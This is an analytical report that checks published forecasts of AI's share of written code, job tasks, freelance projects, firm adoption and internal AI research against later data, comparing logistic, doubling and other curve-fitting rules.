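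## Forecasts of AI-written code and what happened

People who publicly forecast the share of code written by AI rarely specify which data should be used to check the forecast. The same forecast can be right for one company's code and far too high for most others, so each has to be checked against a specific data series.

### 90% of the code in six months

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the best-known forecast on 10 March 2025 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Asked about jobs, he said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, make the design decisions and judge whether the result was secure.

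The first half of the forecast has a deadline of 10 September 2025 at the latest. The second half is only about what "may" happen, so Amodei would not be wrong just because it didn't come true. He didn't define "the code". Fortune (2025) took it to mean all the code produced anywhere, and one of its captions left out the "may".

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) is the most careful check of the forecast on its narrowest reading, which covers only Anthropic's own code. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, published it a little over seven months after the forecast. It counted lines that engineers merged into shared projects and left out data generated to train models. By that definition, AI wrote close to 90% of the code on a minority of teams and more like 50% across the company. Including single-use scripts would probably bring the share closer to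 90%. These are estimates based on public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic staff, and Redwood urged the company to publish a measured figure.

Amodei's account varied. In September 2025 he put Claude's share of Anthropic's code at "70, 80, 90%"; the odds at 90% are almost four times those at 70%. The next month he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams, but not uniformly.

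Redwood also argued that the miss is only mild evidence against Amodei's judgement. If he thought AI was as likely to reach 90% before four and a half months as after, he gave it about a 65% chance of doing so within six months, which left a 35% chance of a miss. Redwood expected a reasonable version of the forecast to come true nine to 15 months after it was made, between December 2025 and June 2026.

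Later statements from Anthropic fit that window. Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote in December 2025 that it had produced every line of the 259 pull requests he had landed in thirty days (quoted in Willison, 2025). In January he wrote that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the code, which Fortune (2026) reported as a figure for the whole company. He may have meant only the Claude Code team, because the post opens by discussing that team and *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026) quotes it as saying "our code". The forecast was also unusually likely to come true at Anthropic, because its engineers have extra reasons to use the product they are building.

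Other large companies were well short of 90%. Google's share was "well over 30%" in April 2025 and nearly half in October, so it can't have been close to 90% in September. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* (2025) reached the same conclusion six months after the forecast, although its figures for Google and Microsoft were five to ten months old.

The forecast was further off for code in general. In DX's survey of developers, AI wrote 22% of merged code in late 2025. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) judged the forecast largely true at Anthropic but wrong overall, with AI writing about 20% to 40% of code at most other businesses. The article gave the forecast's timeframe as six to nine months instead of three to six, which makes the miss look smaller. Its evidence for Anthropic was a single product, Claude Cowork, which Claude had written almost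 entirely.

A fourth reading counts every line written by people or AI, whether or not anyone keeps it. On the forecast's first anniversary, the technology blog Daring Fireball argued in *Claim Chowder* (2026) that AI's share of that total might already be above 90%. It reasoned that people might still be writing about as much code as before, while AI generated ten times as much, largely for programs that nobody would otherwise have written. Ten times as much means odds of 10, or a share of 91%. Nobody measures this total, so the figure is a guess.

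| Reading of "the code" | Near the September 2025 deadline for 90% | Near the March 2026 date for "essentially all" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% (October) | "Pretty much 100%" (January) | Several months late on 90%, then about right if the January figure covers the company |
| New code at Google | Nearly 50% (October) | About 50% (February), 75% (April) | Missed both |
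| Merged code in DX's survey | 22% (late 2025) | 27.4% (early 2026) | Missed both by a wide margin |
| Every line generated | Not measured | Not measured | Can't be graded |

### Claude Code at 20% of commits

O'Laughlin and colleagues made a more specific forecast on 5 February 2026 for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI companies. They estimated that Claude Code wrote 4% of public commits on GitHub and expected that, "at the current trajectory", it would write 20% or more of all daily commits by the end of 2026.

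The share was growing much faster than the 20% forecast implied. Anthropic cited the 4% estimate as double the share a month earlier, according to Amplifying, which tracks coding agents. If the share had kept doubling every month, it would have passed 100% in late June. A logistic curve through 2% and 4% a month apart reaches 99% by the end of December. To reach 20% by then, the odds need to grow by only about 18% a month (own calculations). O'Laughlin and colleagues were therefore assuming that most of the recent growth would fade, which was sensible because one month's growth at such a low share is a poor guide to the rest of the year.

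Later counts cover pull requests rather than commits. A pull request can bundle several commits, and many commits never go through one. Amplifying (2026) found Claude Code's mark on 16.9% of a sample of 1,990 recent public pull requests, and on 17.5% of all public pull requests created in a single day. In another Amplifying sample, which ran to late September, 32.5% of pull requests carried the mark of an agent of any kind. In late October, Claude Code opened about 1.6 million public pull requests a week, roughly three-quarters of the total for the six agents that Amplifying lists. If it had a similar share of agent pull requests in September, it accounted for about 25% of all public pull requests (own calculation).

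On that estimate, Claude Code had passed 20% of public pull requests by late September, ahead of schedule, though its share was nearer 17% in the two direct counts. Its share of commits could be higher or lower than its share of pull requests. Cherny's 259 pull requests contained 497 commits, about two each. If Claude Code opened 25 of every 100 pull requests, with two commits each, and people and other agents opened the other 75, with three each, Claude Code's share of those commits would be 18%. If programmers also saved 100 commits directly, without a pull request, it would fall to 13% (own calculations, using invented rates).

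The wording causes two more problems. The 4% was a share of public commits, but the forecast was for "all daily commits", which include private projects that outsiders can't count. "20%+" also has no upper limit, so an outcome of 60% would count as correct too. If the forecast is read as about 20% of public commits, it was at least the right order of magnitude, while a doubling or logistic forecast from the same two readings would not have been.

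### A backtest on Google

Google's series on AI-written code is the longest from a single company, though its definition changed. The share was about 25% in October 2024 and about 50% in October 2025, and the next reading to show a change came in April 2026. The backtest uses the first two readings to forecast the April 2026 one, with the S-curves capped at 100%.

| Rule | Forecast for April 2026 | Factor by which the odds were too low |
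|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 71% | 1.2 |
| Logistic | 63% | 1.7 |
| Straight line | 62.5% | 1.8 |
| Gompertz | 61% | 1.9 |
| Mirror rule | 59% | 2.1 |
| No change | 50% | 3.0 |
| Actual | 75% | |

All the rules' forecasts were too low (own calculations). The doubling rule came closest, but that is only weak support for using it, because it also forecasts exactly 100% for October 2026. The four other rules that assume growth were 12 to 16 points too low, so choosing among them would have made little difference.

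A forecast with a reasonable range would also have missed the outcome. If the log-odds had grown at between 0.5 and 1.5 times the previous year's pace, the share in April 2026 would have been between 57% and 70%. They actually grew twice as fast as in the previous year.

A forecast from April 2025 is harder to grade, because Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said only that the share that month was "well over 30%". The table shows what different values for the April 2025 share, together with 25% for October 2024, imply for April 2026.

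| Share assumed for April 2025 | Doubling forecast | Logistic forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43% | 41% |
| 33% | 57% | 52% |
| 35% | 69% | 58% |
| Actual, April 2026 | 75% | 75% |

Changing one reading by five percentage points moves the doubling forecast by 26 points and the logistic forecast by 17 (own calculations). Two rounded numbers six months apart are a weak basis for forecasting a year ahead with any curve. Still, every combination of readings and curve gives a forecast that is too low.

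The forecast was wrong because the growth rate rose. If Google's share in April 2025 is taken as 33%, its odds multiplied by about 1.5 in the first half-year, 2.0 in the second and 3.0 in the third. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% assumes that this factor stays constant, while the Gompertz curve and the mirror rule assume that it falls. An S-curve that slows late would not have fixed the forecast, since two readings aren't enough to distinguish it from the other curves.

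Google had changed how it produced code. In April 2025, Pichai told investors that the company was working on "early agentic workflows", according to Alphabet, and most of the AI-written share still came from engineers accepting suggestions. A year later, in Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026), he described engineers directing "fully autonomous digital task forces". Part of the measured jump may come from the change in definition, but even if it doesn't, the earlier slope was measured on a different product.

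The share also appeared to stall just before it jumped. On 4 February 2026, eleven weeks before the 75% announcement, finance chief Anat Ashkenazi said that agents wrote about 50% of Google's code, according to Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). The October figure had been nearly half. The February figure may have been old, since Ashkenazi introduced it as something Pichai had mentioned before. It may also have measured something different, because the October figure covered code generated by AI and the February one covered code written by agents, which would leave out autocomplete. In that case AI's total share was already above 50%.

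### Did DX's share hold steady?

Justin Reock, DX's deputy chief technology officer, described the rise from 22% to 27.4% as holding steady, although the odds grew by 34%. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the share would reach 34% in the next quarter and 50% in about ten months, in late 2026 (own calculations).

DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) put the next reading at 51.9%, a preliminary average for April to June from more than 400 companies. Going by DX's labels, the odds had multiplied by 2.9 in a single quarter, compared with 1.3 the quarter before. The logistic forecast of 34% was 18 points too low, and "holding steady" was off by even more. DX's later summary, *AI in engineering* (2026), reports that AI writes more than half of merged code.

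Reock's explanation, that most teams had not yet adapted to the strong models of late 2025, held up much better than his headline. DX now attributes the jump to newer models, better-integrated tools, practice and company mandates to use AI.

The speed-up may also be partly due to the dates assigned to the readings. DX's *AI-assisted engineering* (2026), the source of the 27.4% figure, covers October 2025 to the end of January 2026. That period overlaps with the quarter of the 22% reading, so the first gap may have been much shorter than three months, and the second was probably longer. If the gaps were one and a half months and five months, the odds grew by about 21% a month in the first and 23% in the second, which is almost no acceleration. A logistic forecast using these gaps would have put the share at about 50% by the second-quarter reading (own calculations, using assumed dates).

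Changes in the survey make both versions uncertain. DX (2025) based the 22% figure on 266 companies and the 27.4% figure on more than 500 organisations. DX also warns that developers may over-report if they think managers reward AI use, or under-report if agents work without them. It interprets the answers as the share of work that developers hand to AI, because people probably remember how often they ask for help better than how many lines of code they get.

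The share of lines could be higher, since AI tends to write longer code than people do, according to DX. In the same companies, the median pull request grew by 64% between July 2025 and June 2026, from 44 lines to 72, which the article rounds up to "nearly doubled".

Respondents to Sonar's survey put AI's share of their 2025 code at 42% and expected 55% in 2026 and 65% in 2027, according to EconoTimes. The odds would then grow by a factor of 1.7 in the first year and 1.5 in the second (own calculation). The odds based on DX's figures grew by a factor of 3.8 between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Sonar counts code that AI "significantly assisted", so the forecast can only be tested against Sonar's own next survey, but respondents seem to have expected a slow continuation of past growth, much like the one the curves projected.

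### When one total hides two trends

Google's and DX's figures count code from both autocomplete and agents. If agents grow quickly from a low base while autocomplete stays flat, the total barely moves at first and then climbs steeply, even though neither trend has changed.

In an invented example, autocomplete writes 20% of a company's code, agents write 2% and people type the other 78%. The odds of the agents' share triple every quarter. Agents replace typing and autocomplete in proportion to their shares, so the ratio between those two stays the same.

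| Quarter | Agents | Autocomplete | AI's total share | Logistic forecast from quarters 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 20% | 22% | |
| 1 | 6% | 19% | 25% | |
| 2 | 16% | 17% | 33% | 28% |
| 3 | 36% | 13% | 49% | 32% |
| 4 | 62% | 8% | 70% | 35% |

The total looks almost flat for one quarter and then exceeds its forecast by 35 points (own calculations). Growth in the odds of the total speeds up because a fast-growing method starts as a small part of a total that an older method dominates. In the earlier examples of mixed groups, growth slowed because the fast adopters finished first and the slow ones held back the total.

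No curve fitted to the total can recover this from the first two readings. A separate logistic curve for the agents' share would be exactly right in this example. Real series won't be so neat, but SemiAnalysis's count had the advantage of tracking a single agent, and it was doubling in a month when Google's and DX's totals seemed flat. That may also be why a forecast of 18% monthly growth from a 4% share held up better than the Google backtest.

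### What forecasters could have known

The company figures available in April 2025 did not support a forecast of 90% by September. Google's odds had grown by a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 in six months, and going from 30% to 90% requires the odds to grow by a factor of 21. A logistic forecast from Google's 25% and 30% would have given 36% for October 2025. Google then reported nearly 50%, so the odds were too low by a factor of 1.8 in the logistic forecast and too high by a factor of nine in Amodei's 90% forecast, if applied to Google. Neither forecast was good, but the logistic one was much closer. Google and others were publicly known to be building agents, which was a reason to expect faster growth, but the figures did not show how much faster or when.

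By October 2025, AI wrote about 90% of the code on some Anthropic teams, while the company average was around 50%, roughly the same as Google's. It was therefore unlikely that a lack of capable tools would cap the share near 50% for software in general. A forecaster could have treated those teams as early adopters, as the wind and solar forecasts did with countries that had started early, and raised the growth rate for everyone else. But Anthropic's teams might have been unrepresentative, and their figures didn't show when others would catch up. Three months later, a forecaster might still have doubted the approach, because Google again reported 50% and DX's figure had risen by only 5 percentage points.

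The evidence was hardest to judge in February 2026. Anthropic's staff were reporting nearly 100%, and Claude Code's share of public commits had reportedly doubled in a month, but the two broad totals looked flat. The agent-only count was the better guide, because it came from outside Anthropic and measured the part of the total that was changing. Sceptics still had good reason to prefer the totals to the staff reports, since Anthropic's staff had an interest in a high number.

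After the jump, forecasters could make the opposite mistake. Starting from DX's second-quarter reading of 51.9%, a logistic forecast for the third quarter gives 76% at the latest quarterly pace and 68% at the average pace over both gaps between readings. A doubling forecast gives 98% (own calculations, treating the readings as a quarter apart). The agents' early growth came partly from replacing autocomplete and partly from DX's respondents catching up with models already months old, and both sources run out. A forecaster in June 2026 therefore had reason to favour 68%, but with only three readings and uncertain gaps between them, a range from 60% to 80% would not have been too wide.

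## The share of job tasks AI can do

Google's and DX's figures measure how much code people hand to AI. To estimate how much of people's work AI could do, researchers have to choose a list of tasks, a standard for success and someone to judge the results, and the estimate depends heavily on those choices. In the autumn of 2025, the best models gave acceptable answers to about 70% of text-based job tasks in one study, matched or beat human experts on 47% of tasks in another, and completed 2.5% of freelance projects in a third. The odds of success in the first study are about 91 times those in the third (own calculation).

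### Sixty thousand ratings

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, is the broadest of these studies. It started from the 18,786 tasks in O\*NET, the U.S. Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. The study used GPT-4 to pick out the tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the worker's time, and 11,768 (63%) qualified. The results so far cover 6,648 of these.

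GPT-5 wrote short, self-contained examples of each task, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers of at most 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation each rated five answers, without knowing that AI had written them. On the nine-point scale, a 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. Of more than 60,000 ratings, 60% were at least 7, 49.7% were at least 8 and 27% were 9, so the share depends heavily on the threshold chosen.

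The researchers fitted a logistic curve to the share of answers rated 7 or higher, using the time T that the task takes a person, in minutes:

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log10(T)

The log-odds of success on a one-hour task are 0.54, a success rate of 63%. On a ten-hour task the rate is 57%. Making a task ten times longer reduces the odds of success by only about a quarter, compared with two-thirds in METR's data on software and research tasks (own calculations). The paper's title refers to this difference. If success falls steeply with length, a better model can suddenly do tasks of a length that earlier models nearly always failed, like a crashing wave. If the curve is nearly flat, better models raise the success rate on short and long tasks together, like a rising tide.

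To measure progress, the researchers added the model's release date to the equation. In this equation, each year raises the log-odds by the same amount for tasks of every length. The data support this assumption, since the curves for models from 2023–2024 and from 2025 have almost the same slope (−0.27 and −0.28) and differ mainly in height.

### From 70% to 92%

For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Using 70% for the later figure, the log-odds rose from 0.41 to 0.85 in 15 months, or by 0.35 a year. If that rate continued for the nearly four and a half years to the start of 2030, the log-odds would reach about 2.4, a success rate of 92%. This is within the range of 88% to 97% that Mertens and colleagues project for 2030, depending on the length of the task.

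| Rule | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Doubling (constant growth factor) | 120% |
| Straight line | 105% |
| Logistic | 92% |
| Gompertz | 90% |
| Mirror rule | 89% |

The straight line adds eight points a year and passes 100% in the first half of 2029. The three rules capped at 100% give results within 3 points of each other (own calculations), because the share had only 30 points left to gain. Mertens and colleagues also tried the complementary log-log instead of the logistic and got similar projections. That formula is a Gompertz curve when the trend in release date is steady.

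The paper also reports that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. This is easy to misread as a constant. On a logistic curve, with c for the yearly rise in log-odds and p for the success rate,

halving time of the failure rate = ln(2)/(c × p)

The halving time therefore gets shorter as success rises. The published range fits a c of about 0.42, which gives a halving time of 2.75 years at a success rate of 60% and 2.2 years at 75%. This c is somewhat higher than the 0.35 from the two rounded readings, and it puts success on the 1.5-hour tasks at 94% by the start of 2030. By the same date, success would rise from the paper's 44% to 89% on very long tasks and from 67% to 96% on very short ones (own calculations).

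By another published estimate, the length of task that models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, compared with seven months in METR's estimate. But when success hardly depends on length, a small gain in the success rate greatly extends the length. If success fell as steeply with length as in METR's data, the same gain in log-odds would double the length only about every 11 months (own calculation). Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

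### Weak points of the projection

The 92% applies only to tasks that passed the first screening. If AI did 92% of those and none of the others, it would do about 58% of all the tasks in O\*NET, and even a perfect language model could do only 63% (own calculations). Many of the excluded tasks are physical, so the ceiling depends on robots, which these data don't cover.

The study also judged written answers rather than the results of using them. The prompt supplied everything the model needed to know, so nobody had to find the right file or ask a colleague, and a bad answer had no consequences. This probably explains why installation, maintenance and repair has the highest success rate of any job family (69.0%) and legal work the lowest (49.8%), since AI can write a decent repair plan without touching the machine.

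Raters also make mistakes, which distort the trend in the same way as the errors of a program that detects AI-written code. Suppose, for illustration, that raters accept 90% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. If the measured share rises from 60% to 70%, the true share of good answers has risen from 40% to 60%. On a logistic curve, the true share would reach 96% by 2030, but the measured share would be only 88% and could never pass 90% (own calculations). Models wrote all five answers that each rater saw, so the ratings don't show how often the same people would accept a colleague's work.

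The projection covers more than four years but rests on a trend of only 15 months. Mertens and colleagues call it an upper bound, because growth in computing power may become too expensive to continue and progress in algorithms and hardware may slow. Both are good reasons to expect a slowdown eventually. But the newest model in their data dates from August 2025, and the odds of AI-written code at Google and in DX's survey grew faster after that than before. Mertens and colleagues are still collecting survey answers, so a wave with current models could test the projection. For 1.5-hour tasks, the trend implies a success rate of about 78% to 81% in late 2026 (own calculation). A much higher figure would show that the projection is not an upper bound.

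### Whole freelance projects

A stricter test uses complete pieces of work that a client would pay for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers 240 projects that freelancers had done, such as 3D models, animated advertisements, floor plans and data analyses. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and good enough for a reasonable client to accept.

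The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In the summer of 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, up from 4.17% for the previous leader. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). In the table, the readings are spaced four months apart, which puts the second at about February 2026. Each forecast uses the two readings before it (own calculations).

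| Date | Measured | Projects out of 240 | No change | Logistic | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 | | | |
| February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 | | | |
| July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 | 4.2% | 6.9% | 7.0% |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 | 15.8% | 45% | 60% |

The first two readings were nearly useless for forecasting because they differ by only four projects, and sampling error alone could put the true value of the first anywhere from about 1% to 5%. A logistic curve through them gives 11% for November 2026, so the forecast odds were too low by a factor of more than five. A logistic curve through the second and third readings was only 4 points too high, while the doubling forecast was 19 points too high. When the share was 2% to 4%, the logistic and doubling forecasts agreed and were both badly wrong. By November the 100% limit mattered, and the logistic forecast was clearly better.

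Some of the rise came from giving agents a better setup. At launch, each agent could spend at most $30 per project, according to *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a page by Scale AI, which helped build the test. For the summer results, the Center for AI Safety raised the limit to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. It also gave agents more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised drafts. Forecasters don't know how much of the growth would have happened with the old setup, and they can't expect the setup to improve this much every few months.

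Missing and automatic grades can also move the score. Fable 5 first appeared at 16.1% because evaluators had graded only 218 projects before the U.S. government restricted access to the model. The Decoder reports that it would have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the ungraded projects. An automated judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, while human graders gave it 6.25%, although the judge had matched human graders on earlier models. If the organisers had switched from human to automated grading, the switch alone would have made the series jump.

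Hinchcliffe notes that the leading score has doubled roughly every three months and warns against projecting that to 2030. At that rate, the score would pass 100% in early March 2027. A logistic forecast at the pace of the last four months gives about 73% for that month, or 58% to 84% if the pace is between half and one and a half times that (own calculations). The highest achievable score may be below 100%, since a second professional would not always match the first one's work either.

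The success rate was flat or slightly higher for longer projects, which agrees with the nearly flat curve in the ratings study. Agents still couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but they finished coding and digital art that would take a person hours in minutes. A forecast of the length of tasks AI can do, like METR's, therefore can't simply be converted into a share of all remote work.

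### Comparisons with experts

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) falls between the other two tests. It draws on the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who averaged 14 years of experience. An expert ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a person. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, shows the share of wins unless the reader chooses to include ties, so two charts of the same test can show different numbers.

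GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 13.7% on wins plus ties, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results in September 2025 with 47%, CoinGeek reported. Patwardhan and colleagues described the improvement as roughly linear, which also fits a logistic because any S-curve looks roughly linear around its middle. If the two scores are treated as 15 months apart, the straight line gives 65% for spring 2026, the logistic 69% and the doubling rule 91% (own calculations). By then the best model in OpenAI's updated results had reached roughly 74%. The logistic came closest but, like the forecasts for Google, was too low.

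Later rankings use a different scale. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* gives the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, an Elo rating of 1,866, which is based on head-to-head results. In the version of Elo that the Remote Labor Index uses, a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 of winning, so Elo points are rescaled log-odds and have no upper limit. A forecaster can convert the rating into a share, and so extend the series that ran from 13.7% to 74%, only if human experts have a rating on the same scale.

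Even very high scores on either test would not mean that AI could do the whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, unlike much office work. Their colleague Hong, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and reported that none met the standard the institute expects of its employees.

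### What firms expected and what they did

The U.S. Census Bureau has also collected businesses' forecasts of their own AI use since 2023. Every two weeks, its Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks a representative sample of firms whether they use AI and whether they expect to in six months. These forecasts can be checked against the AI use that firms report six months later.

| When firms answered | Expected six months later | What happened |
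|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 | The share would grow by over a quarter | It grew by 14% |
| Early 2025 | About 9% | In line with expectations at the end of June |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Over 20% | Just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026 |

The first and last rows are from TechInformed's summary of *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a paper by the government economists Highfill and Samuels, and the middle row is from the Federal Reserve (2026). Highfill and Samuels describe a learning curve in which firms first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and most recently at about the expected rate.

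Firms' recent forecasts of their AI use were accurate, but six months ahead is an easy test. Firms already know much of their budget for that period, and a forecast of no change from the 18% who used AI at the end of 2025 would have missed by only about 3 points. Small differences grow quickly in longer forecasts. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, firms expected use to rise from 18% to 22% within six months. If the odds of use kept growing at that pace, half of firms would use AI by about the end of 2028. At the pace of the actual rise, to 21%, it would take until about the end of 2029 (own calculations).

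In November 2025 the Census Bureau broadened its question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to AI use in any business function, including marketing and bookkeeping. The share of firms reporting AI use rose from about 9% in June to about 18% at the end of the year, and much of that rise probably came from the new wording. A logistic forecast through those two readings would have given 33% for mid-2026, 12 points too high (own calculation). Firms answering the new question did not know the old series, and their own forecast was much better.

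### Counting tasks, hours or wages

The 18% counts all firms equally, whatever their size. Weighted by employment, the share in the same Census Bureau survey was 32%, because large firms use AI more. Another employment-weighted estimate is 78%, partly because, according to TechInformed, firms with fewer than 50 employees are 95% of all firms but have only 26.6% of the workers. Weighting can't explain the whole gap between 18% and 78%, because it raises the Census Bureau figure only to 32%. The rest must come from differences in the sample, the question or the definition of AI use.

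The same choice arises with tasks. In an invented example, a firm has 80 one-hour tasks that pay $30 an hour and 20 projects of 20 hours each that pay $60 an hour. AI can do 70 of the short tasks and four of the projects.

| Weighted by | Calculation | Share AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 74 / 100 | 74% |
| Hours | 150 / 480 | 31% |
| Wages | $6,900 / $26,400 | 26% |

All three are reasonable measures of how much of the firm's work AI can do. But if AI improves mainly on short, cheap tasks, a forecast for the count can come true while the share of wages hardly changes.

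Weighting matters much less in the ratings study because success there hardly depends on task length. Job families with long tasks have somewhat lower success rates. For example, the rate is 55.6% for computer and mathematical work, where tasks average 20.2 hours, and 68.0% for healthcare support, where they average 1.3 hours. Weighting each family by its hours instead of its number of ratings lowers the overall success rate from 60% to about 58% (own calculation). Weighting individual tasks by length would lower it a bit more.

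The Remote Labor Index reports both the number of completed projects and their dollar value, and an agent's share of the projects could be very different from its share of the dollars. The average project cost $633 and the median $200, so an agent that completed the cheaper half would have an automation rate of 50% but earn at most about 17% of the money (own calculation). The forecasts above are for the number of projects, so they don't show how quickly the dollar share will rise.

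### When easy and hard tasks share one total

In the earlier examples, combining groups of programmers or companies slowed the total's growth, and combining autocomplete with agents sped it up. When a total combines easy and hard tasks, its growth can slow down and then speed up, even if each group follows a logistic curve.

Suppose AI starts with a success rate of 80% on the easy half of tasks and 2.5% on the hard half. The odds of success double every year in both groups. The last column shows a logistic forecast fitted to the total success rate in years 0 and 1 (own calculations).

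| Year | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Total | Logistic forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 2.5% | 41% | |
| 1 | 89% | 5% | 47% | |
| 2 | 94% | 9% | 52% | 53% |
| 4 | 98% | 29% | 64% | 64% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 62% | 81% | 74% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 87% | 93% | 81% |

The total grows more slowly in the second year, as the easy tasks run out, then faster when the hard tasks reach the steep part of their own curve. A forecaster looking at the total in year 2 might think it was levelling off just above 50%. The forecast is almost exactly right for four years and then falls 12 points too low, although the underlying pace of progress has not changed.

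An average success rate of 60% could therefore mean that AI succeeds six times in ten on every task, or that it always succeeds on six tasks in ten and always fails on the other four. If the truth is close to the first, the projection of 92% by 2030 needs only the current trend to continue. If it is close to the second, the projection depends on how fast AI improves at the tasks it now fails, and the past rise in the average contains little information about that. Success rates by job family all lie between about 50% and 69%, a range narrow enough for one curve to fit them all, but rates for individual tasks within a family could vary much more. Researchers could check this by using ratings of different models' answers to the same task to fit separate trends to the tasks that older models usually passed and the ones they usually failed.

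## The share of AI research that is automated

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at tasks their researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that in October agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's summary of the report, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

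| Tasks and rule | March 2026 | October 2026 | May 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours, doubling | 23% | 46% | 92% | 184% |
| 2–4 hours, logistic | 23% | 46% | 71% | 87% |
| 4–8 hours, doubling | 13% | 35% | 94% | 254% |
| 4–8 hours, logistic | 13% | 35% | 66% | 87% |

The projections are this report's own calculations. In seven months, the odds grew 2.85-fold for the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold for the longer ones. If the log-odds for the shorter tasks grow at 0.5 to 1.5 times their recent pace, the share will be between 59% and 80% in May 2027.

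The two logistic forecasts cross in December 2027, after which agents would succeed more often at four-to-eight-hour tasks than at two-to-four-hour ones. That is possible, but odd enough to suggest that at least one growth rate won't last or that something other than the agents' ability is affecting the figures.

### How OpenAI judges a task

A September post with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), describes the method behind similar figures for January to July. The November figures presumably use a similar method. The data come from coding-agent sessions in OpenAI's research organisation, which includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI classifier looks for evidence of how each task ended and labels it a success or a failure. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and leaves out those with an uncertain outcome.

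Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could change the measured success rate a lot. If a fifth of all tasks had no clear outcome and agents completed 46% of the rest, their success rate on all tasks could be anywhere from 37% to 57% (own calculation; the one-fifth figure is hypothetical).

The count also depends on whether successes must be unaided. In the September data, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so including those tasks would have more than doubled the count.

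The biggest difficulty is that researchers choose what to delegate. The 46% is a share of the tasks they handed over, and OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October. Researchers who learn which jobs agents do well will send them more of those, which will raise the success rate even if the agents stay the same. Researchers who trust agents more may also give them harder work, which would lower the success rate. OpenAI reported that longer and higher-level tasks were becoming more common.

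### Different kinds of research work

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of complex inference coding tasks (Udinmwen 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Inference code runs a finished model for its users. The odds of success on monitoring were about 11 times those on inference coding. If both odds grew at the same pace as those for the two-to-four-hour tasks, inference coding would reach 79% about 16 months after monitoring did (own calculations).

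With a gap that wide, a change in the mix of tasks can look like progress. Suppose there were only these two kinds of task and their success rates never changed. If monitoring grew from 10% to 39% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 46%. Something like this may have happened, since monitoring was one of the categories in which OpenAI's use of agents grew most between January and August. Fitting a separate curve for each kind of work would avoid the problem, but would require several readings of each.

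In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic measures something broader, how much of AI research and development AI itself performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the procedure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work logs, messages and documents and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each type, and a separate copy of Claude then rated its level of automation.

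By August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, weighted by the time people would take, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously, so the automated share depends on which level of automation counts.

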